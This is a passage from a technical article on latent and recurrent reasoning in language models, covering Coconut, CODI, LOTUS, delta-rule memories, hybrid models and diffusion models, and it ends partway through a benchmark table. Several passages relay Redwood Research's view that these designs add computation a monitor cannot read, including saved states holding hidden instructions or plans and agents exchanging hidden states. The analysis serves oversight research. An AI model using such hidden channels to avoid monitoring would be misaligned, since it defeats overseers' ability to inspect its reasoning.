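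They also argue against simply maximising reward, because the model would settle on a few successful paths and forget the rest. They train it to sample each path in proportion to its reward instead:

reward = quality of the answer × exp(−*λ* × number of thoughts)

With *λ* at 0.1, a five-thought path should get about 1.65 times the weight of an equally good ten-thought path. Because the model could stop after any thought, training can score the answer it would have given at each point. If *R*ₜ is the reward for stopping after *t* thoughts, *π*ₜ the probability of stopping there and *q* the probability density of the next thought, training pushes the model towards

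*q* (1 − *π*ₜ) *π*ₜ₊₁ / *π*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ / *R*ₜ

The left side compares stopping after one more thought with stopping now. A thought therefore becomes more likely if it improves the answer by more than the penalty for taking it, and each thought gets its own feedback. Zou and colleagues report accuracy 9.5 percent higher than strong latent baselines, with reasoning 27.2 percent shorter, on average. Early in training, they still anchor the thoughts to written solutions when available, because random exploration in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly finds states that are meaningless to the model.

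### The gap above one billion parameters

CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but not on larger models. Hao and colleagues had already found that Coconut helped a larger model less. With one thought per step, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0 percent with answers alone to 31.7 percent on Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 42.2 to 43.6 percent on Llama 3 8B. The researchers suspect that the switch to hidden states is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on text.

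Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compare the methods at three model sizes in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Their own method, LOTUS, was published in June 2026. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Answers only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
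| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

As model size increases, the gap between CODI with SIM-CoT and written reasoning grows from 0.1 to 2.3 to 9.2 points. The latent methods improve with size, but written reasoning improves faster.

LOTUS closes most of the gap by no longer feeding the hidden state at one position into the next, which is the defining step of continuous thoughts. It places 150 learned filler positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each written step. The whole model then runs over all the positions in parallel six times, and each loop receives the previous loop's output at the same position.

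After the last loop, the model's ordinary output layer scores every position against the matching token of the written solution. In the lawn problem, the first block would have to predict the tokens of "4 − 2 = 2". This gives the latent states a direct target, which *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes as infeasible. At run time, the model computes the answer from the vectors at these positions without ever converting them into words.

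Fan and colleagues argue that scoring each position separately need not mix steps from different solutions, because the loops compute all the positions jointly and a further loss on the final answer favours combinations that fit together.

The ablations suggest that both the loops and the targets are necessary. At 3 billion parameters, the looped design scored 63.3 percent without any target for the latent positions, a point above CODI with SIM-CoT. Adding the targets raised the score to 70.0 percent. The design scored 14.6 percent with all the targets but only two loops, and 49.7 percent with six loops but a single position per step.

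The claim of parity is fair for this benchmark, although LOTUS is slightly behind written reasoning, by 1.5 points alone and 0.9 points when combined with CODI's matching loss. Fan and colleagues also emphasise that LOTUS beats written reasoning on the average of three other maths sets, 63.9 to 62.1 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because CODI with SIM-CoT also beats written reasoning on that average but trails it badly on GSM8K.

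LOTUS reduced thinking time per problem from 339 to 133 milliseconds, and from 964 to 141 when the written version used full sentences. These figures come from a processor handling one problem at a time, where computing extra positions in parallel adds almost no time. By a rough count, LOTUS makes 900 position updates (six loops over 150 positions), while the compact written solutions take about 25 tokens. On a busy server whose processors are already full, that extra arithmetic would take more time, and the advantage could disappear.

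It is also unclear whether the recipe extends to much longer solutions. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, so six blocks are enough, and LOTUS has to write out the rest of any longer solution. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens on hard problems. Using a block for every step of such a solution would take a lot of compute, and the developer would still need to obtain the written steps first.

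### Carrying a hidden state beside every token

Coconut, CODI and LOTUS all confine latent reasoning to a short stretch before the answer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, remove that boundary. Their model writes ordinary text, but each input combines the token just written with the top hidden state that produced it:

next input = (*A h*ₜ) ⊙ σ(*B E*(*x*ₜ₊₁))

*A* and *B* are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number, and σ scales each number of the token's contribution to between 0 and 1. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part passes through. Wang and colleagues chose this asymmetry to prevent the model from relying on the token alone, although a small experiment with a symmetrical version showed no sign of that problem.

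The extra computation per token is two matrix multiplications, less than 1 percent of a forward pass. The model still samples a word at every step, so reinforcement learning should also have varied reasoning paths to learn from, which Coconut's thoughts do not provide.

To keep training parallel, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model more than once. The first pass is ordinary. Before each later pass, they shift the top hidden states one position to the right and combine them with the tokens, then process all positions in parallel again. With *k* passes, a hidden state can influence inputs up to *k* − 1 positions later. They train the model to predict the text on every pass.

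Compute limits training to a few passes, but at run time the feedback continues for hundreds or thousands of tokens. In one test, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens, using one pass for 75 percent of batches and two for the rest. It worked at two passes but became unstable beyond that. Switching 3 percent of all batches from two passes to three removed the instability, and the loss stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. The switch added little compute, since it raised the average only from 1.25 to 1.28 passes per batch. Wang and colleagues can't explain why three passes suffice, and some schedules that used less compute failed.

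Models with 1 billion parameters and hidden-state feedback, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or approached standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. With two or three passes over the prompt, they matched the validation loss and multiple-choice accuracy of models trained on twice as much text. The gains extended to maths and coding, and the same trained model performed better with the feedback on than off.

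This feedback does not increase the maximum number of sequential steps during writing, but the longest paths can now run through the hidden state, from the first generated token to the last, without passing through the written tokens. Training with three passes directly rewards the model for carrying information across only two tokens, so it may not learn to use paths anywhere near that long. But Wang and colleagues report that the feedback often shortened the written reasoning, which they regard as preliminary evidence that the model keeps intermediate results in its hidden state instead of writing them down.

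## Building a compressed memory that carries hidden state along the text

The full-bandwidth transformer returns its top hidden state to the first layer at every token. Other models carry hidden information along the text in a more limited way, with some layers keeping a recurrent state, the fixed-size compressed memory described earlier. Developers adopted these memories mainly to process long texts with fewer computing resources. How much hidden reasoning they add depends on the rule that updates them.

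### Trading exact recall for a fixed size

Attention can look up any past token, but its key-value cache grows with the text. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, as in the comparison of recurrent memories in *FG²-GDN* (2026), every token adds 256 numbers to the cache of one attention head. A 128 by 128 memory matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The matrix is larger than the cache for shorter texts, but 512 times smaller at 32,768 tokens.

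In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in which three quarters of the layers have such a memory. At 16 bits per number, the memory takes about 1 megabyte per layer, however long the text is. An attention layer with eight sets of keys and values takes 128 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. A sliding-window layer, which attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, takes 16 megabytes.

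### From adding to correcting

The simplest recurrent memory, linear attention, is the horizontal recurrence given earlier without its decay factor *α*:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

reading = *S*ₜ*q* = Σ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*)

Ordinary attention exponentiates each match *k*ᵢ · *q* before summing, which lets the best match dominate but requires keeping every key until the query arrives. Without the exponential, the model can add up each key's contribution in advance and discard the keys.

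Overlapping keys cause errors when the memory is read. Suppose the memory stores the number 3 under the key (1, 0), then 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The memory is now 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4). Reading it with the first key gives 6 instead of 3, and reading it with the second gives 6.8 instead of 5, because each reading also includes 60 percent of the other entry.

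Perpendicular keys would not interfere, but a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 of them. Two unrelated keys in that space typically overlap by about 9 percent, so after 1,000 such entries the combined interference would be nearly three times as strong as the value the query should retrieve.

One remedy is to restore the factor *α*, so that old entries fade. With *α* at 0.99, an entry falls to 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and below 1 percent after 500. Mamba-2, a state-space model (a type of recurrent layer derived from control theory), computes *α* from the current token, so it can keep its memory through filler and clear it when the subject changes. But the same *α* scales the whole matrix. In the example, an *α* of 0.5 at the second step gives readings of 4.5 and 5.9. The decay weakens the first entry, and would do so even if the two keys were perpendicular.

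The delta rule changes only what conflicts with the new entry. Before writing, the model reads the memory with the new key and stores the difference between the result and the new value:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

Here *β* sets how much of the error to correct. In the example, the memory after the first entry is (3, 0), and reading it with the second key returns 1.8. The error is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. With *β* = 1, the model adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8), so the memory becomes (4.92, 2.56). Reading with the second key now returns exactly 5, but reading with the first returns 4.92 instead of 3, so the rule has stored the latest entry correctly and distorted the older one.

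The same formula follows from treating the memory as a small model in training. Its task is to return *v* when given *k*, and its recall error is

*ℓ*(*S*) = ½ ‖*Sk* − *v*‖²

The gradient of this error with respect to *S* is (*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ. The delta rule subtracts *β* times this gradient from *S*, which is one step of gradient descent. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes updating a memory along the text look much like training a layer.

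Gated DeltaNet, now common in large models, combines the delta rule with decay. Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single decay factor *α* with a separate one for each key dimension. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), this lets it preserve some features while forgetting others faster, though a single *β* still controls each correction. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing the old value from writing the new one.

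### Memories that train while the model reads

If one gradient step is useful, a model could use a better optimiser, or a memory with more structure than a matrix. Test-time training (TTT) does this as the model reads. In a simplified form, its update is

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *η*ₜ∇*ℓ*(*S*ₜ₋₁; *k*ₜ, *v*ₜ)

where *η* is the learning rate and *S* can stand for the weights of a small neural network. With a matrix, squared error and no decay, the formula reduces to the delta rule. Titans, a later design, adds forgetting and momentum, so that a surprising passage keeps influencing the updates for some time after it. Zhu and colleagues compare TTT with plain gradient descent and Titans with Adam, the optimiser that developers commonly use to train whole models.

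Such memories are harder to compute in parallel because each gradient depends on the memory from the previous step. The usual compromise is to divide the text into chunks and compute every gradient in a chunk from the memory at the chunk's start. Only the final memory passes to the next chunk. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 64,000 tokens needs 1,000 sequential updates instead of 64,000.

Chunking also changes what the memory stores. Suppose both entries in the earlier example fall into one chunk and the memory starts empty. Each correction is computed without the other, so their sum is (6, 4) and the readings are 6 and 6.8, as with plain addition. DeltaNet can avoid this error because its update is linear in the old memory, which lets software rearrange the calculation without changing the result.

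In these designs the memory belongs to one layer. A more ambitious kind of test-time training updates the model's own weights while it reads, by backpropagating its next-token error. An error measured at the output then changes weights in lower layers, which process the next passage. Ordinary transformers have no such path. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is most concerned about a variant called TTT-E2E, which also trains the starting weights so that later updates work well, by backpropagating through many of those updates. Redwood argues that this directly rewards the model for recording unreadable intermediate results in its weights. Occasional updates would still carry much less information than a continuous thought at every token.

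### Memory tokens between segments

A model can also keep its memory in a few extra positions instead of a matrix. The Recurrent Memory Transformer, introduced in 2022, reads a long text in segments and processes a few memory vectors alongside each one. It then feeds the top-layer states of those vectors into the first layer at the start of the next segment.

These vectors work like continuous thoughts that are passed on once per segment. They go through the whole stack each time, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of segments. In a 32-layer model that reads 50,000 tokens in segments of 500, information can pass through up to 100 × 32 = 3,200 layer steps without having to become a readable token. As with Coconut, training is slow because the steps must run in sequence, here one segment at a time.

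### Converting a trained transformer

Developers can make a recurrent model without pretraining one by replacing a trained transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, then training the new layers to imitate the old. Zhu and colleagues describe several methods, including SUPRA, which replaces the attention in Llama 2 or Mistral models with linear attention and trains on about 20 billion tokens, at roughly 5 percent of the cost of pretraining a recurrent model.

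MOHAWK first trains the converted model to match how each of the original's layers mixes information between tokens, then to match its hidden states, and finally to reproduce its predictions. Training a model based on Microsoft's Phi this way took 3 billion tokens. LoLCATs changes even less. It trains the replacement layers to match the old attention, then uses small adapters that affect 0.2 percent of the weights to recover the remaining lost quality. Zhu and colleagues report that at 8 billion parameters, the converted models come within 1 percent of the originals on MMLU.

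MMLU questions are short, so they hardly test whether a fixed memory can replace a cache of many thousands of tokens. Answering them also relies mostly on facts stored in the MLP layers, which the conversion changes little. A converted model could therefore match the original on MMLU and still forget a name from page 2 of a long contract.

### Reasoning or only storage?

A memory that changes 10,000 times over a text seems to perform 10,000 steps of computation. For linear updates this is misleading. All the matrix updates up to and including the delta rule have the form

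*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁*A*ₜ + *B*ₜ

where *A* and *B* depend on the current input and not on the memory. Two updates in a row give

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ₋₁(*A*ₜ*A*ₜ₊₁) + (*B*ₜ*A*ₜ₊₁ + *B*ₜ₊₁)

which is again a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, as with the cup swaps earlier, and finish 1,000 of them in 10 rounds. When the model writes, it still updates its memory one token at a time, but the same result was available from a much shallower calculation.

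How much a linear memory can compute depends on *A*. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove that S4, which uses the same *A* at every token, and Mamba, which uses diagonal matrices, can compute only functions in TC⁰, as is also true of fixed-depth transformers. Under the usual assumption about that class, neither can track an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five items. The reason is easiest to see with diagonal matrices, because multiplying them only multiplies their corresponding entries and so gives the same product in any order, while the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

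The experiments agree with the proof. A one-layer classical recurrent network learned to combine rearrangements of five items at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. Mamba and S4 never needed more layers than the transformer, and often needed fewer. All three also needed extra layers on an easier problem that is in TC⁰, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from training rather than from limits on what the architecture can express.

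The delta rule avoids this limit if *β* can exceed 1. Its matrix is *A* = *I* − *βkk*ᵀ. With *β* = 2 and the key (0.71, −0.71), multiplying by *A* swaps the two columns of the memory, so a row (3, 0) becomes (0, 3). Each token can therefore perform one swap. Since any rearrangement is a series of swaps, a row of five numbers could track five cups through a list of any length.

With *β* below 1, the update can shrink the part of the memory that lies along the key but cannot reverse it. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, cites a proof that linear memories of limited precision cannot tell whether a text contains an odd or even number of ones if all their updates shrink in this way. Steifer gets around this restriction by writing every bit twice, so that two consecutive updates can together make a change that a single update cannot.

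Current models differ in this choice. Olmo Hybrid allows *β* up to 2, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not, according to Merrill, Li and colleagues. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) derives that every scaling factor in Kimi Delta Attention lies between 0 and 1. A developer could lift the restriction by changing one character in the formula, and an outside reader would see no difference in the text.

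When a memory's update is nonlinear, for example because it passes the old state through max(·, 0), two steps no longer merge into one of the same form. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the depth of circuits that could reproduce each kind of network. A transformer needs depth proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, which is about 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens. Linear memories need roughly three times that depth. Nonlinear memories whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length probably need depth proportional to the square of the logarithm, which is 256 to 400. With much higher precision, there may be no substantial shortcut.

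To test this, they trained networks on inputs up to size 100 and tested them up to 300. One task was to follow a path through a graph whose links arrive in order. Only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect on larger graphs, while DeltaNet, Mamba and the transformer got much worse. Another task was to multiply long series of small matrices, which linear memories can express if *A* is rich enough. DeltaNet did about as well as the nonlinear network on this task, and Mamba and the transformer did much worse.

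These results suggest that Mamba-type memories mostly store information, while delta-rule memories can also track a state as it changes. Following chess moves or the variables of a program requires such tracking, and *M²RNN* (2026) proposes nonlinear matrix memories for language models for that reason. Developers who adopted them would give up parallel training along the text, and that parallelism is the main reason linear memories displaced older recurrent networks.

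A model that combines a memory with attention can solve some problems without written steps. In Steifer's example, the model receives a string of bits and then a position, and must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string (whether it has an odd number of ones). For 1, 0, 1, 1 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the parity is odd, so the answer is 1. One Gated DeltaNet layer can keep track of the parity while two attention layers look up the bit, so the model answers immediately.

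A model with only attention must write a number of steps that grows as a power of the text's length. A model with only Gated DeltaNet fails, however much it writes, unless its memory has about one bit for every bit of the string, because the relevant position is specified only after the string. Steifer proves this for models with fixed numerical precision and hand-chosen weights, so training may not find the solution. But many ordinary requests have the same structure, such as listing the events in a log that occurred while a certain user was signed in. A transformer might write down each sign-in and sign-out, while a hybrid could track them without writing anything.

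### Hybrid models on long texts

Several large models now combine attention layers with layers that carry a compressed memory. Qwen3-Next has 48 layers that alternate runs of Gated DeltaNet with attention, and its successor Qwen3.5 has a similar design. Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H mixes attention with Mamba layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) groups Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 with Gemma 4 and gpt-oss because all four keep full attention in only a minority of layers. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss save memory with sliding windows instead, so they carry no compressed summary.

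As the text grows, the remaining attention layers soon use most of the memory. In a 32-layer model with one attention layer in four and the per-layer sizes given above, the 24 recurrent layers take about 25 megabytes at 32,000 tokens, while the eight attention layers take 1,024 megabytes. The hybrid needs about a quarter of the memory of a full-attention model, but its cache still grows with the text.

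Olmo Hybrid offers the best-controlled comparison with an ordinary transformer at this scale. Merrill, Li and colleagues kept Olmo 3's full-attention layers and replaced its sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. The table shows scores on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. YaRN rescales the model's position signals for longer texts, while DroPE removes them and relies on the recurrent layers for word order.

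| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The 14.1-point gain at 64,000 tokens comes from two changes. The hybrid leads by 6 points with the same position method, and dropping the position signals (DroPE) adds another 8. Merrill, Li and colleagues did not report Olmo 3 with DroPE alongside these scores, so part of the 8-point gain might not depend on the recurrent layers. At 4,000 tokens, where the old windows covered nearly the whole text, the hybrid is 3 points worse.

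In pretraining, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49 percent fewer tokens. It also finished with higher scores in mathematics (27.0 versus 23.3) and on the varied reasoning tasks of BBH (52.2 versus 48.6). Zhu and colleagues had not found evidence of better reasoning in 2025, and these scores begin to provide it. They don't show that the memory itself carried out reasoning steps, because a model that learns more from each token should improve on most tests.

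Programming is the natural place to look for better state tracking, but the hybrid scored lower there after pretraining, 17.1 against 19.6. It scored slightly higher after a further training stage, but the researchers had also changed the data and batch size for that stage. Merrill, Li and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the wider range of problems that a hybrid can express. That may be right, though the benchmark results support it only indirectly.

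*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models, attention retrieves information, while the linear layers help construct the query that determines what attention retrieves. This held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and in larger models the work was spread over several blocks. The compressed memory therefore stores earlier text and also helps determine which parts of it attention retrieves.

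### What a stored state hides from a reader

As long as the whole text is available, a linear memory hides only slightly more than a key-value cache does. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute it from the visible tokens, and like the cache, it can affect only its own layer and those above. Redwood therefore considers Mamba and DeltaNet a moderate increase in unread sequential computation, and test-time training a substantial one. For this reason, it considers Kimi K3 somewhat harder to monitor than a normal transformer.

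A compressed memory is harder to inspect than attention. An attention head's weights show which earlier tokens it looked up, though not what it used them for, while a memory matrix holds only a blend of what was stored. The memory (6, 4) could come from storing 3 and 5 under the two keys in the example, or from storing about 7.2 once under the key (0.83, 0.55). Both produce the same two numbers, so inspecting the memory can't reveal which one happened.

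The change is larger when a developer saves the state and reuses it without the text. An assistant might read a company's files in one session, save its recurrent memories, and load them at the start of the next. The second transcript would begin with the user's question, even though the model already held the results of the first session. A reader of that transcript could not tell whether the state contained a summary of the files, a confidential detail, an instruction hidden in a file, or a half-finished plan.

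For the 24 recurrent layers above, the saved state has about 210 million bits, roughly the same as 12 million tokens at 17 bits each. Its usable content must be far smaller, but even a tiny fraction of those bits would hold more than a written summary of 1,000 tokens. Some current agents keep written notes between sessions, and a monitor can read those before the agent uses them again.

If each session starts from the state that the last one saved, chains of unread computation can continue for weeks. Redwood finds this somewhat less worrying than continuous thoughts, because the loop runs much more slowly. Redwood is more concerned about groups of agents that send one another hidden states instead of messages. Each agent's chain of steps might be no longer than before, but the total amount of unreadable computation would grow with the number of agents. Once a developer has a model that can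 work from a saved state, passing that state to a second copy may take very little extra engineering.

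## Refining a whole answer by repeated denoising

A diffusion language model drafts many positions of its answer at once and revises the draft over several passes, whereas the models described so far do not revise a token once they have written it. The draft usually consists of tokens, so people can read it between passes. Some reasoning designs refine vectors instead and produce readable text only at the end.

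### Blanking text and restoring it

Masked diffusion trains a model to fill in blanks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it to train LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. For each training text, they draw a number *t* between 0 and 1 and blank each token with probability *t*. The model then predicts all the missing tokens together, using the words on both sides of each blank. Training minimises the average of

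−(1/*t*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | blanked text)

where the sum covers the blanked positions and *x*ᵢ is the original token at position *i*.

If the answer "48 + 24 = 72 km in total" counts as eight tokens, *t* is 0.25, the blanks fall on 24 and 72, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 4 × (0.69 + 0.22), or about 3.7. Dividing by *t* gives lightly blanked texts, which have few positions to score, the same weight on average as heavily blanked ones. The averaged loss is also an upper limit on −log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, so lowering it makes LLaDA better at generating text as well as filling gaps. BERT, an older gap-filling model, always blanks the same share of a text, but LLaDA has to train on every share because it starts each answer from blanks alone.

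To generate an answer, the model proposes a token for every blank, keeps the proposals it is most confident about and blanks the rest again. If a fraction *t* of the answer is blank before a pass and a fraction *s* is blank after it, the model re-blanks *s*/*t* of its new proposals. With eight positions and four equal passes, it re-blanks six of eight proposals, then four of six, two of four and none of the last two. In this invented example, the question is how far someone runs in four hours at 12 kilometres an hour and then four more hours at 6.

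| Pass | What the model proposes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 + 12 = 60 km in total | _ + _ = _ _ _ _ |
| 2 | 48 + 24 = 62 km in total | 48 + 24 = _ _ _ _ |
| 3 | 48 + 24 = 72 km in total | 48 + 24 = 72 km _ _ |
| 4 | 48 + 24 = 72 km in total | 48 + 24 = 72 km in total |

On pass 2, the model proposes both distances and their sum together, so it cannot base the sum on the distances it has just chosen. By pass 3, the distances are part of the input, and the addition is easy. With only two passes, the model would have to keep four proposals per pass, and it might have to fix a distance and the sum in the same pass.

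In theory, the model should choose at random which proposed tokens to blank again. Nie and colleagues instead blank the ones the model is least confident about, which they found effective. Tokens kept after a pass never change, so an early mistake stays in the answer.

### Filling many positions without contradictions

Suppose the model has to name an American city, and New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. At the first position it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and at the second it does the same for "York" and "Angeles". If it fills both positions in one pass, it chooses each word independently, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one position per pass avoids these mismatches but takes as many passes as there are tokens, which loses the speed gained by filling positions in parallel.

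The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise used in DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind made by converting Gemma 4. Gemma 4 is an ordinary model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for each token. At every position, DiffusionGemma's sampler measures the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is zero when the model is certain. It accepts positions from the most certain to the least and stops once the entropies of the accepted positions add up to more than 0.1. In the city example, each position has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler accepts one word and leaves the other for the next pass. It can accept a hundred positions in one pass if each has an entropy of 0.001.

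DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks, and replaces each proposal the sampler rejects with a new random token. In training, each token has probability *t* of being replaced by a random one. Nothing marks which tokens are wrong, so the loss covers every position. The model can therefore change any token until the draft is finished, which LLaDA can't do.

The model makes at most 48 passes over a draft. It stops earlier if the average entropy falls below 0.005 and its top choices have not changed since the previous pass, and on average it needs about 12 passes. Working in this few passes required a second stage of training, which combined reinforcement learning with training to reach the same quality in fewer passes. This stage raised the average score on two hard tests by 10 points and the number of tokens per pass from about 5 to nearly 20. Before this stage, a limit of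 48 passes often made the model repeat the same words endlessly. The repetition also met the stopping rule's test for certainty, which ended the draft early.

LLaDA can't use a key-value cache, because with attention in both directions a new token can change the hidden states at every earlier position. DiffusionGemma therefore generates longer answers in blocks of 256 tokens. After finishing a block, it runs the text through the network again with ordinary one-directional attention, stores the keys and values, and starts on the next block. It can't revise earlier blocks. A 2,000-token chain of thought takes eight blocks, and between blocks the model works from finished text, as an ordinary model does. Nie and colleagues also let the fine-tuned LLaDA generate in blocks from left to right, though mainly as a sampling strategy.

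### Denoising vectors instead of words

Earlier text-diffusion models turned each word into its embedding, added random noise to the vector and learned to remove it. At the end they had to convert the cleaned vectors back into words. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* explains that this works badly because real words occupy a tiny part of the embedding space. The cleaned vectors often end up between words, and rounding them to the nearest word then produces incoherent text. Nie and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of this type with 1 billion parameters needs 64 times the computation of an ordinary one to match its performance. For masked diffusion, they cite 16 times the computation to reach the same likelihood, but argue that likelihood is an indirect guide to performance on tasks.

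Latent diffusion for reasoning avoids rounding altogether. In LaDiR, as Ouali and colleagues describe it, an autoencoder first learns to compress written solutions into a few vectors. A language model then learns to produce those vectors from noise, given the question, and writes the answer from them. The vectors form a continuous thought, and each denoising step refines all of them together.

Their own method, FLaRe, uses flow matching. It mixes random noise with the compressed solution (the code) in proportions that depend on a number *u*:

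*z* = (1 − *u*) × noise + *u* × code

The model receives *z*, *u* and the question, and learns to predict the direction of travel, code − noise, by minimising the squared error. If one entry of the noise is −1 and the matching entry of the code is 3, the right prediction is 4, and each of 20 equal steps moves that entry by 0.2. When the model generates, it starts with only noise and the question, so the early predictions matter most. Training that spread *u* evenly gave the worst results, and the final recipe trains mostly near pure noise.

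A more exact code made the model's answers less accurate. Going from 8 to 32 vectors of 512 numbers raised the share of solutions that the autoencoder could restore perfectly from 96.8 to 99.4 percent, but answer accuracy fell from 47.1 to 25.4 percent. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model has to invent every detail the code preserves from the question alone. They got better results by corrupting the codes in training, so that a code close to the right one still decodes to a sensible solution.

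In a last stage, the model generates eight thoughts for each new question, decodes them and keeps the distinct solutions that end in the right answer. Training also backpropagates from the final answer through all the denoising steps. This stage raised FLaRe's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3 to 59.1 percent with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 62.5 percent for written reasoning, 55.6 for CODI and 40.6 for LaDiR. With the 3B model, FLaRe still trails written reasoning, as other latent methods do, by 65.2 percent to 72.4.

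Ouali and colleagues also report that FLaRe, using only two denoising steps, reaches 97 percent of the accuracy of written reasoning at a quarter of the latency. But FLaRe's score of 59.1 is about 95 percent of the 62.5 for written reasoning, and the 3B scores give 90 percent. The 97 percent figure presumably uses a different run of the written baseline, and it applies to only one model size.

Fresh noise also gives FLaRe a different thought on each attempt at a question. With 16 samples, the share of questions with at least one correct decoded solution was 14.7 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. The other latent methods normally produce the same thought every time, and they gained at most 5 points when the researchers added noise to those thoughts.

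### How deep is "infinite depth"?

The 2025 survey by Zhu, Peng and colleagues presents diffusion as a route to "infinite depth", since a model can in principle refine a draft indefinitely. The number of sequential steps grows with the number of passes. In a model with 32 layers, 12 passes allow up to 384 layer steps before any token of the draft is final. The first token of the answer can benefit from all 384, compared with 32 in an ordinary model with as many layers.

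A diffusion model runs more layer steps than an ordinary model before the first word appears, but fewer over a whole passage. An ordinary 32-layer model writes 256 tokens in 256 passes, or 8,192 layer steps. A diffusion model of the same depth that finishes the same block in 12 passes runs 384, less than a twentieth as many, which is why it is faster.

Masked diffusion also has a hard limit. LLaDA keeps at least one token per useful pass and never changes it again, so it completes a draft of *N* blanks in at most *N* passes. Its maximum depth is therefore the same as for *N* written tokens. DiffusionGemma can in principle revise indefinitely, but with early stopping switched off, its accuracy improved up to 48 passes and very little afterwards. Before the second training stage, it had kept improving up to 192 passes, so the plateau reflects how the developers trained the model. A developer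 who cared less about speed could probably train it to benefit from more passes.

The model's working space stays the same size however many passes it makes. A draft of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000 holds at most 256 × 18 = 4,608 bits. DiffusionGemma also carries one vector per position from pass to pass, which adds a large but fixed amount of space. The model discards the hidden states inside each pass when the pass ends. A calculation with many intermediate values could therefore run out of space in a single block long before it ran out of passes. A written chain of thought, by contrast, gets longer with every step and keeps its earlier results.

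In FLaRe, additional steps mostly make the thought easier to decode. When Ouali and colleagues raised the computation spent on thinking from a tenth to half of what written reasoning uses, the accuracy of solutions decoded from the thought rose by 24.2 points, but the accuracy of the model's direct answers rose by only 1.8. The decoder writes its solution token by token, so part of the 24.2-point gain comes from ordinary written reasoning.

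### Accuracy and speed from LLaDA to DiffusionGemma

LLaDA showed that masked diffusion could produce a general language model. Nie and colleagues trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA and Llama scored about the same on the academic questions of MMLU (65.9 and 65.4 percent). LLaDA did better on the maths problems of GSM8K (70.7 to 53.1), but worse on everyday situations in HellaSwag (72.5 to 79.1) and on the programming problems of MBPP (38.2 to 47.4). The two models learned from different data, which may explain the lead in maths. For a better comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary models on LLaDA's data. As training compute rose to 10²³ operations, the two kinds of model improved at similar rates on six tasks.

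*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled this family to 100 billion parameters. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* includes a later version, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, and Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except in the last two rows. All the models may write out their reasoning.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, denoising | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Mercury 2 |
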